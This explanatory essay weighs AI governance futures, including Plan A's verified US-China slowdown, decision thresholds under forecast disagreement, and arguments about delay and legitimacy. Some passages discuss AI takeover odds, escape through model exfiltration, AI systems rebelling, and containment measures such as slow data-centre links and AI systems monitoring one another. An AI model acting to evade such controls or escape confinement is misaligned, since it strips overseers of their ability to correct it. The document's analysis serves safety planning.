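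Hanson is more willing than most to accept machine successors. Replying to readers of *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he prefers an unconstrained age of emulated minds to an endless reflection, and he thinks such an age would probably contain more of what he values than today's world does. Others in the discussion see little in such an age that people today value. The emulations would at least descend from human minds. AI that wasn't copied from a person might have no feelings, in which case its success would benefit nobody.

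In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding shows that the choice is less clear than it sounds because "a future dominated by AI" could describe rule by software, rule by emulated brains, or a society whose human members gradually replaced parts of their brains with technology. In the last case, people would never hand over power, but their descendants might be mostly artificial. AI could also hold limited power in a democracy or unlimited power in a tyranny.

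Humans and AI systems could share a society without settling who should inherit it. Bostrom and colleagues describe a voting system in which anyone who creates a new mind splits their vote with it. A person who made 999 copies of themselves would share a single vote with all of them. MacAskill suggests paying AI systems for their work and making contracts with them, so that they have something to lose by rebelling. An AI that valued every dollar equally and had a 50% chance of taking over a $1,000 trillion economy would demand $500 trillion not to try. One that disliked risk might settle for far less, so MacAskill wants developers to train AI to be risk-averse.

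Keeping people in control for now, while protecting AI systems from cruelty, seems better than permanently keeping control or permanently giving it up. People can give AI more power later if they learn that it has interests and good values, but they may be unable to take power back. The danger is that those in control would benefit from never looking for evidence of those interests and values.

### Criteria for people who want different things

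Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask how superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever those priorities are now, rather than choosing an ideal society. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. Someone who cares a little about sharing wealth and someone who cares a great deal start at different points on the map, but superintelligence may give both a reason to move in the same direction.

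The approach works only if the arrows form a pattern. Bostrom and colleagues find 12 criteria under four headings:

| Heading | If AI creates this situation | People should give more weight to |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Enormous growth becomes possible | Reaching safe superintelligence, soon enough for people now alive to benefit |
| Efficiency | AI could destroy humanity | Safety research and caution |
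| Efficiency | Rivals may fail to cooperate, with catastrophic results | Being able to impose order if nothing else would prevent disaster |
| Efficiency | Rapid change strains institutions | Avoiding chaos and conflict |
| Allocation | Everyone bears the risk | Giving everyone some of the benefit |
| Allocation | A tiny share of resources could achieve a great deal | Making sure that share is not zero |
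| Allocation | Wealth and power may suddenly shift | Continuity, and limits on concentration |
| Population | People could mistreat digital minds without noticing | Preventing such mistreatment |
| Population | Digital minds could multiply very fast | Planning how many new minds to create |
| Process | The problems are new, deep and technical | Wisdom, technical knowledge and fresh thinking |
| Process | Events move very quickly | Deciding fast, or slowing events down |
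| Process | Old rules stop making sense | Adapting laws and norms |

The argument for giving everyone a share starts from fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would face the same risk of extinction as its developers, so she should receive some of the gains if things go well. Most people also have a selfish reason to agree, as long as nobody knows who will end up rich. The same is true of power, since most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

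Bostrom and colleagues call the criterion about tiny shares "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small amount. Whether a poor country gives 0.1% of its income to foreign aid or nothing makes little difference, but the difference is enormous if the country is so rich that 0.1% could give everyone on Earth an excellent life. With that much wealth, whether the powerful care about others at all matters more than how generous they are.

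Some widely accepted principles would need new protection, such as the idea that a deal is fair if both sides consent. An AI that could talk almost anyone into anything would make consent nearly worthless, so the law might have to require that people have their own AI adviser.

These criteria can conflict. An authority strong enough to prevent every catastrophe might itself concentrate more power than anyone else could. The arrows also show only the direction to move, not how far. Someone who favours a 10% tax today and someone who favours 50% could both raise their preferred rate and still disagree. Even so, the criteria are useful in negotiations, because people can accept many of them without giving up their own ideals.

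### A test case: abundance that a few firms own

If AI makes most goods abundant within ten years and a few firms own most of the machines, what people should do depends partly on how abundant the goods are. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a world in which 5% of output would pay everyone $40,000 a year. Output would have to grow 50- to 75-fold from its 2017 level to reach that point, or roughly 50% a year for ten years. With the 18% annual growth in Korinek and Suh's model, it would grow only about fivefold in that time. Five per cent of output would then pay each person roughly $2,800 to $4,400 a year, and paying everyone $40,000 would take 45% to 72% of output.

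So in the first world, the owners could make everyone comfortable and hardly notice. In the second, sharing on that scale would mean a serious fight over taxes. The proposals have different implications for what to do about the firms:

| Target | What its supporters have most reason to do |
|---|---|
| Fixed ideal | Whatever the ideal prescribes, from public ownership to no taxes at all |
| Piecemeal improvement | Relieve poverty as it appears, and act on ownership once it causes visible harm |
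| Viatopia | Guarantee incomes, and stop the firms from turning wealth into lasting political power |
| Long reflection | Delay irreversible uses of the wealth, such as claims on space |
| Nozick's framework | Respect fairly acquired property, and protect people's right to form and leave communities |
| Paretotopia | Agree early on a division that makes everyone better off, even if the owners stay much richer |
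| Deep Utopia | Secure incomes, then help people find worthwhile things to do |
| Rapid acceleration | Let the firms keep growing and rely on competition to lower prices |
| Community-led technology | Give affected communities power over the machines, including the power to refuse them |
| Permanent human control | Keep people in charge of the firms and their AI |
| AI successors | Find out whether the AI workers have interests, and let those that do share in the wealth |

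Most of these targets support or at least allow a guaranteed income. The main exception is Nozick's framework, if taxes pay for the income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains his example of the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. If a million fans each choose to pay 25 cents to watch him, Nozick sees no injustice in his keeping the $250,000. By the same reasoning, AI firms could keep fortunes that customers willingly paid them.

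Nozick does allow two kinds of complaint. People may demand compensation if others' acquisitions leave them worse off than if natural resources had stayed unowned. An economy full of cheap goods would usually meet this low standard, but someone who could no longer afford land or food might have a case. People may also complain if the firms acquired their property unjustly. If the firms trained their AI on work they had no right to use, his principles could require them to compensate the work's creators.

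In the Forum discussion of viatopia, one reader offered a more market-friendly answer, suggesting that it might be enough to prevent monopolies and tax harmful side effects. Ord replied that an efficient market can still leave billions of people poor. Under economists' theorems, markets can reach the best distribution only after a possibly enormous transfer of wealth. The reader agreed that the plan would have to include redistribution.

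The targets differ most over when to act. If ten companies have an equal chance of owning almost everything, each has a 90% chance of losing, so all of them could gain by promising now to share. Once one company has won, it no longer has that reason to share. Supporters of viatopia and Paretotopia should therefore press for an agreement in the first few years, when the companies are still rivals and most people still have jobs. If a piecemeal reformer waited for mass unemployment, one company might already have won and no longer need to bargain.

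They also differ over whether an income is enough. A person with $40,000 a year and no influence stays comfortable only as long as the owners, or a government that depends on the owners' taxes, choose to keep paying. Drexler hopes that defences could protect the weaker side, but here they would have to protect citizens who have no army and no work to withhold. Supporters of viatopia and community-led technology have good reason to ask for something harder to take away than an income, such as public ownership of part of the computing power or voting shares in the firms.

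## Choosing what to do when the forecasts disagree

People who disagree about when AGI will arrive, or about which society to aim for, still have to decide what to do this year. A rough projection can be enough for that, because often they need to know only whether a probability is above or below some threshold, and sometimes the same policy is best across the whole range of estimates in dispute.

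### Three policies and one probability

Suppose a government has to choose a policy for the next few years. It could prepare for an emergency, for instance by protecting AI companies against theft and drafting powers to stop a dangerous training run. It could slowly build institutions, such as a well-staffed regulator. Or it could choose a flexible mix of measures that help in either case. Let *p* be the probability that AGI comes early, and suppose the policies have these values on a common scale:

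| Policy | Value if AGI comes early | Value if it comes late | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency preparation | 10 | 0 | 10*p* |
| Slow institution-building | 1 | 5 | 5 − 4*p* |
| Flexible mix | 5 | 4 | 4 + *p* |

The mix is better than institution-building if *p* is above 0.2 (4 + *p* > 5 − 4*p*). Emergency preparation is better than the mix if *p* is above 4/9, or about 0.44 (10*p* > 4 + *p*). Between those thresholds, the mix is best.

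Two advisers who put *p* at 25% and 40% therefore don't need to settle their disagreement, since both should recommend the mix. Advisers at 43% and 46% would recommend different policies, but the choice matters little, because at 46% emergency preparation is worth 4.6 and the mix 4.46. A wrong choice loses a lot of value only when *p* is far from a threshold. For example, a government that built institutions when *p* was 90% would get 1.4 instead of 9.

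The competing forecasts lead to different choices. If "early" means before 2040, the LEAP experts' answers imply a *p* of about 20%, where institution-building and the mix are equally good. The AI Futures Project's forecasts imply perhaps 90%. Someone who trusts both groups equally gets 55%, which makes preparing for an emergency the best choice. The mix is better only if they give the AI Futures Project less than about 35% of their trust.

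The values in the table matter as much as the probability. If emergency preparation were worth 20 in the early case, it would be the best policy whenever *p* was above 21%, even though AGI would probably come late. For a small foundation, emergency preparation might be worth only 5 in the early case, and the mix would then be at least as good at any value of *p*. So two organisations with the same forecast can be right to choose different policies, because one can achieve more in an emergency than the other.

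Splitting the budget equally between the emergency programme and institution-building would be worth 5.5 in the early case and only 2.5 in the late one, if half the money buys half the benefit. The mix does better in the late case because it consists of measures that are useful either way. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* looks for such measures in case AI starts to do AI research by itself. They must cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if this turns out to be unlikely. They also must not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that somebody could easily misuse. The measures that pass include giving the government more insight into AI research and developing technology to verify agreements between countries that distrust each other.

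Waiting for better evidence is another option. At *p* = 30%, the best policy is the mix, worth 4.3. A government that knew which case it was in could always choose the right specialised policy, and would get 6.5 on average. Real evidence is less reliable. Suppose a year of research identifies the right case 80% of the time. If the result is "early", *p* rises to 63% and the government prepares for an emergency. If it is "late", *p* falls to 10% and the government builds institutions. This is worth 5.26 on average, nearly a point more than the mix. But if starting a year later would reduce every policy's value by more than about 18%, the government should adopt the mix at once. Delay also does the most harm if AGI is coming early. It is usually sensible to start on the mix and fund the research at the same time.

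### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

Sarma and colleagues, whose RAND report separated AGI's capability from its deployment and its effects on society, advise planners to keep their plans flexible and to agree beforehand on triggers. A trigger is an observable event that sets off the next step of a plan. RAND's analysts have worked in a similar way for decades. In 1993 they described assumption-based planning, a method for the US Army in which planners list the assumptions their plan depends on, ask which could fail, and choose signposts that would give early warning of a failure. The planners then act to keep the assumptions true and prepare in case any fail.

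A government that assumes AGI is at least ten years away could use the pace of AI research as a signpost. It might decide now that if AI doubles the speed of progress at two leading companies, every new model must be tested by outsiders before its developer uses it for research. People with very different forecasts can accept such a rule. Those who think AGI is decades away expect the rule never to affect them, and those who expect AGI in 2027 get the protection they want.

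A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. If an emergency measure takes two years to prepare and the warning sign appears one year before AGI, preparation has to start without waiting for the sign. Someone also has to be able to see the sign. METR could measure the acceleration at Anthropic because the company gave it access, and the public cannot check most of the evidence. A law giving governments access to such data would have to come before any trigger that relied on it.

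Bostrom uses a model to support triggers. In this model, nobody knows how dangerous a new superintelligence is, and developers test it repeatedly as they make it safer. A system with a 99% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 99% of the time, while one with a 10% chance fails 10% of the time. The best strategy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance. The tests expose very dangerous systems but are poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one, since systems at either level usually pass. They also don't improve safety if a company launches regardless of the results.

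### Plan A: ten years bought by agreement

Triggers and flexible measures do not specify where society should end up. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a much more complete attempt to choose a future and describe how to reach it. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this agreement, called Plan A, and presents the events that follow as a forecast of its results.

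Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, follows the scenario year by year:

| Year | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2029 | China accepts an American proposal. Both countries declare their AI chips, admit inspectors and pause all new training |
| 2030 | Training resumes under joint rules, and companies have to publish their methods |
| 2032 | The American economy grows by about 50% in a year |
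| 2035 | AI equals or surpasses the top human experts in every field, and governments stop further increases in its abilities |
| 2035–2040 | AI systems at this level help researchers find out how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend |
| 2040 | People begin to hand important institutions over to AI they trust, and careful development of superintelligence begins |

In an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, explains the plan's four principles. Governments should buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion. Companies should publish almost everything about how they train AI, so that outsiders can spot dangerous methods or hidden loyalties. AI should spread widely, so that no company or country has exclusive use of a large number of genius-level AIs. And the arrangement should be reversible, so that if it breaks down, nobody can race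 ahead using all the computing power built in the meantime.

The plan relies on controlling chips because they are hard to hide. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of them, and only a few factories can make them. Governments could follow new chips from the factory and trace existing ones through sales records. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing chips. The group calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive lead. Kokotajlo expects the monitoring devices to add only 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre.

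Each country would also place its new data centres within its rival's reach, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If one country broke the agreement, the other could destroy its data centres. The group calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

During the pause, safety would depend more on confining AI systems than on trusting them. Data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards would search visitors for storage devices, and AI systems from rival companies would watch each other and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, so development would stop at the level of the best human experts.

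Alexander gives four reasons not to delay AI for much longer than a decade or two. Treaties break down. The United States and Russia kept nuclear arms limits for decades and then let them lapse, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted only a few years. Hidden chips give a cheater a growing advantage. Chips and methods keep improving, so a university might eventually be able to train what now takes a city-sized data centre. Pandemics, wars and other dangers continue while people wait for AI that could help with them.

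If a treaty has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, but only a 21% chance of lasting 30 and an 8% chance of lasting 50. Anyone who thinks researchers need 50 years to make superintelligence safe should therefore worry as much about the treaty as about the research.

### A slowdown with explosive growth

People would still get richer very quickly during Plan A's "slowdown". In a footnote to AI Futures Project's scenario, the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year. By comparison, growth settles at 18% a year in Korinek and Suh's model of an economy in which machines do every task. Under Plan A, governments would even have to limit growth to one doubling a year so that no country could outgrow and then crush the others.

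In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Everyone receives a "citizen's dividend", which Alexander puts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Hamamoto, who checked the scenario again in October after several revisions, gives $45,000 for 2032, about $1 million for 2035, and 17% of people employed in 2038. These differences matter less than the shared assumption that robots soon become cheap and capable enough to remove nearly every bottleneck in the economy.

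In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Mowshowitz considers the plan's economic forecasts too optimistic but thinks the plan would still work if growth were slower. This is plausible because bottlenecks that held back growth would also protect jobs, so fewer people would need the dividend. But governments would have less to offer the countries and companies whose cooperation the plan needs.

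### How good the odds are

Eli Lifland, another of the authors, estimated how Plan A and its rivals would turn out if the United States attempted each from early 2029. Hamamoto reports the results, along with the range of probabilities that five of the authors gave to each plan's actually happening:

| Plan | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
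|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow down under a verified agreement | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects to gain time | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through American regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than plans B to D. Kokotajlo is somewhat more hopeful than the table about both the risk of Plan A and its likelihood. He told Rodriguez and Cox that it would carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe, and the interview gives a 5–20% chance of something like Plan A happening. He compares even this recommended plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

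A plan with a one-in-ten chance can still be worth promoting. By Lifland's figures, a campaign that turned a race into Plan A would raise the chance of a great future by 32 percentage points. A campaign that backfired, so that the country raced when it would otherwise have regulated, would lower that chance by 15 points. The campaign would therefore do good on balance as long as it was at least half as likely to succeed as to backfire. Part of the plan would also be useful on its own. Ryan Greenblatt, another author, thinks verification and strong transparency would help a lot even if governments carried them out badly.

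Timing is a harder problem. Plan A begins in 2029, but by November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody slowed development. Alexander thinks the verification technology needs another year or two. If the group's newest forecast is right, the monitoring devices could arrive too late, so work on them cannot wait for a trigger. Kokotajlo now favours starting with American regulation and then inviting China to match it. He reasons that Chinese companies rely heavily on American progress, so slowing one country would slow the other too.

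### What critics say about Plan A

People who do not expect superintelligence soon see little reason for any of these measures. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario deeply implausible, and Mowshowitz agrees that anyone with Lee's expectations should oppose them. Governments could narrow this disagreement by building the inspection system now, at modest cost, and restricting training only if AI passed agreed tests of its ability to do research.

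Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has the opposite worry. He calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work. He expects people and AI systems to agree on wrong answers about alignment and then press ahead. He would stop development altogether, and hopes that attempting Plan A would produce enough alarming evidence to persuade governments to do so.

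Tom Davidson of Forethought warns that chips keep accumulating while governments limit AI's abilities, a buildup he calls "dry tinder". Kokotajlo agrees that after some years there could be ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. If, for illustration, each tenfold increase made an intelligence explosion five times as fast, a hundredfold increase would shorten a year-long explosion to about two weeks.

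The threat to destroy data centres is supposed to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that a country would carry it out. Nuclear deterrence succeeds if nobody fires, whereas destroying compute also has to work after one side has cheated. The other side would then have to wreck much of the world's economy, including its own share, to restore the balance. A government might hesitate for several days, which could be too long. He leans towards limiting the number of chips first and letting methods improve slowly. That would leave less compute to drive an intelligence explosion, though improved methods are easier to steal than buildings full of chips.

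Publishing methods has a similar drawback, because nobody can withdraw them once others have read them. If a published method let people train dangerous AI on ordinary hardware, inspecting large data centres would no longer help.

Séb Krier, who once worked on AI policy for the UK government, objects most to the power Plan A gives states. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes him describing a "cadre of elites" that would cap the world's computing power and decide which research to permit. He thinks that trial and error has served societies better than grand plans, and that the inspection system would catch countries that break the agreement but wouldn't stop governments from abusing it.

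Plan A's defenders reply that it has no world regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could read the evidence behind a ban. More companies would reach the frontier, and ten extra years would allow far more trial and error than a race lasting months. The defenders also ask what new power the plan would create, since the American president can already seize control of a company's production or block its exports.

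They are right that a race leaves less time to learn from mistakes. Their answer on state power is weaker. A president who wants to misuse an AI company today has to improvise, whereas Plan A would provide a permanent staff of inspectors, a register of every large computer and companies used to asking permission. Public evidence would restrain a government that fears its voters and courts. It would be less of a restraint in China, where Krier doubts that regulators would let the public see what they were doing.

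### Stricter and looser ways to slow down

Aaron Scher and co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed something stricter in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is probably less than the leading models of 2023 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need supervision. Inspectors would monitor every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, introduced in 2022. The agreement would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could keep using existing AI.

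This would prevent most of the buildup of computing power and methods. But governments would have to police research that may need only a few people and a modest computer. The agreement also has no planned end and would last until people could develop superintelligence safely, so it depends more than Plan A does on a treaty that holds for decades. Scher and co-authors think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it promptly, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet.

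MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) lists separate actions. A government could buy military AI from several suppliers and require it to obey the law, which would make a coup harder. A country with a comfortable lead could keep people involved in AI research so that the research moves at a human pace. The Netherlands, Japan and other countries that supply essential chip-making equipment could use that position to bargain for a say. A new space law could make claims outside the solar system depend on international agreement, a clause few people would bother to oppose now.

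He wants major new laws to have expiry dates. Thomas Jefferson held a similar view, arguing that every constitution should lapse after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". A modern precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first worldwide satellite network. Its founders signed interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. Other countries joined partly because they knew the first terms were temporary.

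MacAskill is more hopeful about cooperation between the United States and China than the usual talk of a race suggests. If each country can quickly see the other speed up and respond, both do better by going slowly. This holds only while cheating brings a limited advantage. If a few months of secret work were enough for a decisive lead, the other country would have no later chance to respond. MacAskill warns that many items on the list may prove misguided or harmful. But a government can try them one at a time, whereas Plan A and the treaty need two rivals to act together on a huge scale.

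| | Plan A | Scher and co-authors' agreement | MacAskill's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of new AI | Continues slowly, then pauses at the level of top experts | Stops above a low limit | Continues, more slowly if possible |
| AI research | Public, with bans on the most dangerous methods | Banned if it leads towards superintelligence | No general limit |
| When it ends | Around 2040, or later if AI is still unsafe | When superintelligence would be safe | Each rule has its own expiry date |
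| Greatest weakness | A breakdown would be very dangerous | It has to last a long time | It may be too little if AGI is near |

### The case for going faster

About 170,000 people die every day, or 620 million in ten years. Bostrom argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. A patient may be right to postpone the operation until surgeons improve, but not to postpone it indefinitely.

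He works out how long to wait if the only aim is to give people now alive the longest expected life. People without superintelligence die at a rate *m*₀ of 2.5% a year, and with it at a rate *m*₁ of about 0.07%. Safety work makes the risk of a fatal launch fall at a rate *r*. Waiting longer is worthwhile until that risk is down to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

In plain terms, people should wait as long as another year of safety work would save more of them than would die in the meantime. The formula gives these delays:

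| Yearly reduction in the risk | Launch when the risk is down to | Delay if it starts at 20% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 13 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 4 years | 4.5 years |

Someone who thinks the risk is 20% should accept only a short delay. But Lifland gives a race a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover. If such a takeover would kill everyone and safety work cut the risk by 10–20% a year, the best delay would be 9 to 13 years, about what Plan A proposes. So for anyone as worried as Lifland, the formula that is supposed to favour speed supports waiting about a decade. Plan A disagrees with the advocates of speed mainly about how dangerous AI is and how quickly research can make it safer.

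Plan A might also reduce the number of people who die waiting for superintelligence, because the scenario has AI curing many diseases during the pause. Bostrom calculates that if medicine slowed age-related decline by 90%, fewer people would die during a 50-year wait than during a ten-year wait today.

When to pause is also a separate question from how long to pause. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the actual system, so he would move quickly towards AGI and pause briefly before its full release. Plan A follows part of this advice by stopping for a long time at the expert level, but departs from it by going more slowly before that point.

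The advice changes if future generations count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that each second's delay in settling our group of galaxies loses room for at least 100 trillion human lives. But he argued that avoiding extinction matters more than hurrying, because a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of the billions of years that galaxies last, while extinction loses all of them. He concluded that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

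Both calculations assume that somebody can set the length of a delay. But a pause needs people to enforce it, and Bostrom worries that a strong system of control could push society towards totalitarian rule. An exception for national security could move AI from companies into the military, where fewer people can see what is happening and the AI would be more useful in a coup. A temporary pause could also become permanent. If the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to wait another decade, each group of leaders may postpone the launch, while old and sick people who would rather take the risk never get to decide.

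These dangers depend on the form of the pause. A company that uses its lead to work on safety needs no inspectors, and its pause ends when a rival catches up, but current leads are only months long. A worldwide ban lasts longer and leaves projects nowhere to escape to, which would also make a bad ban hard to end. If governments choose an agreement, they can reduce the danger by limiting inspections to large data centres, keeping the inspectors separate from the police, and making the powers expire unless legislatures renew them.

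### Whether anyone knows enough to steer

The long list of ways in which a pause could help or backfire raises a deeper doubt, which the philosopher Hilary Greaves calls cluelessness. Every action has countless effects that nobody can foresee. For example, stopping to help a stranger may delay a passing driver and change who meets whom, and so who is born. Greaves thinks we can treat such effects as cancelling out, because we have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones.

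Choosing is harder when there are definite reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. A pause in AI development gives safety researchers time, but it may also strengthen a dictator or let computer chips accumulate. Greaves calls this "complex" cluelessness. Andreas Mogensen goes further in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) and argues that if we count all the long-run effects, we may be unable to say even that giving to a charity that prevents malaria is better than giving to one that grants the wishes of sick children.

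Mogensen's argument assumes that our evidence often supports a range of probabilities rather than a single number. If a government can say only that *p* lies between 10% and 60%, each of the three policies is best somewhere in that range and none is better than another throughout, so the calculation doesn't determine which to choose. If research narrows the range to between 25% and 40%, the mix is best at every point, and the government can choose it without settling on a single probability.

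One reply to cluelessness is that a careful person should pick a best guess and act on it. This allows a decision, but someone whose guess could as easily have been 15% or 50% has reason not to trust it much. A better reply is that we are more clueless about some actions than others. Cluelessness is a serious objection to claims that a pause will improve civilization in a million years, but a much weaker one to preventing a coup or learning how to check whether an AI is lying, because these would bring large benefits that people alive now would see and could matter for longer in known ways. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem, since leaving AI to companies and rival governments has consequences that are just as hard to foresee.

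### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can help bring about what it describes. If investors believe that AGI is five years away, they pay for more chips and researchers, and AGI may arrive sooner. Governments that read about a race may start one. The researcher Richard Ngo, who helped improve Plan A, objected to presenting AI as a race with China. Mowshowitz dislikes that framing too, but thinks people in Washington would ignore a scenario that left it out. Writers repeat such a forecast because their readers already believe it, and so it sustains itself.

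Forecasts can also benefit the people who make them. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves uses "deep hype" for promises that attract money and attention for years because they concern a vague, distant transformation that nobody can check. In his account, uncertainty helps the people who make the promises. AGI seems too important to miss and too urgent for ordinary democratic control, so regulation looks like an obstacle. Warnings of catastrophe can have the same effect, since a company that says its product might end the world is also claiming that the product is powerful.

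This is a good reason to ask who gains from a forecast, but it does not show the forecast is wrong. In Todd's comparison, company heads were too optimistic, but superforecasters and the public, who had much less to gain from hype, underestimated progress most. Critics and safety organisations also have reputations and funding at stake. The best protection against bias is to judge forecasts by their results, and to prefer those that name a date and an event others can check.

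Some forecasts are meant to prompt action that would make them wrong. Millions of people read *AI 2027*, including the American vice president, JD Vance. If its warnings led to a slowdown, its dates would turn out too early partly because people had believed them. Forecasters can allow for this by publishing two dates, one that assumes people respond to the forecast and one that assumes they don't. A reader who sees only one date may conclude that action is futile or unnecessary. The AI Futures Project partly addresses this by stating that its 2027 date assumes no deliberate slowdown.

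### Who may choose

Two governments would carry out most of Plan A. Alexander calls the other countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would receive data centres, access to AI and some of the wealth. According to Hamamoto, the dividend outside the United States would average $1,200 a year when Americans get $45,000, and $9,000 when Americans get $1 million. Plan A calls this a concession to political reality and does not defend it as fair.

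They have a reasonable answer to the charge that they are choosing for everyone. A proposal imposes nothing on anybody. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it is still good to recommend what would be best, even to an audience that will probably not listen. Without any plan, a handful of companies would make many of the same choices, and the rest of the world would have even less say. But this shows only that a race is also illegitimate, not that two governments have the right to settle the matter between themselves.

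Any launch date for superintelligence will be better for some people than for others. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less time to wait, while healthy people in rich countries can wait longer. A parliament of well-off people might choose a long delay, and a company founder hoping to escape death might choose no delay. Future generations cannot take part in the decision, and any AI systems with interests of their own would have no vote under current law.

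The harder a step is to reverse, the wider the agreement it should need. A country can pass an ordinary law requiring its companies to publish their safety tests, and repeal it if it works badly. An inspection agreement between the United States and China should give other countries a real vote on rules that apply to them, and it should lapse unless the members renew it. The handover at the end of Plan A would be much harder to reverse, because people would give AI control over so many institutions that they could no longer shut it all down. An elected government can claim authority to delay the handover for a few years, but a mandate from one election, in one or two countries, is far too little to justify carrying it out.
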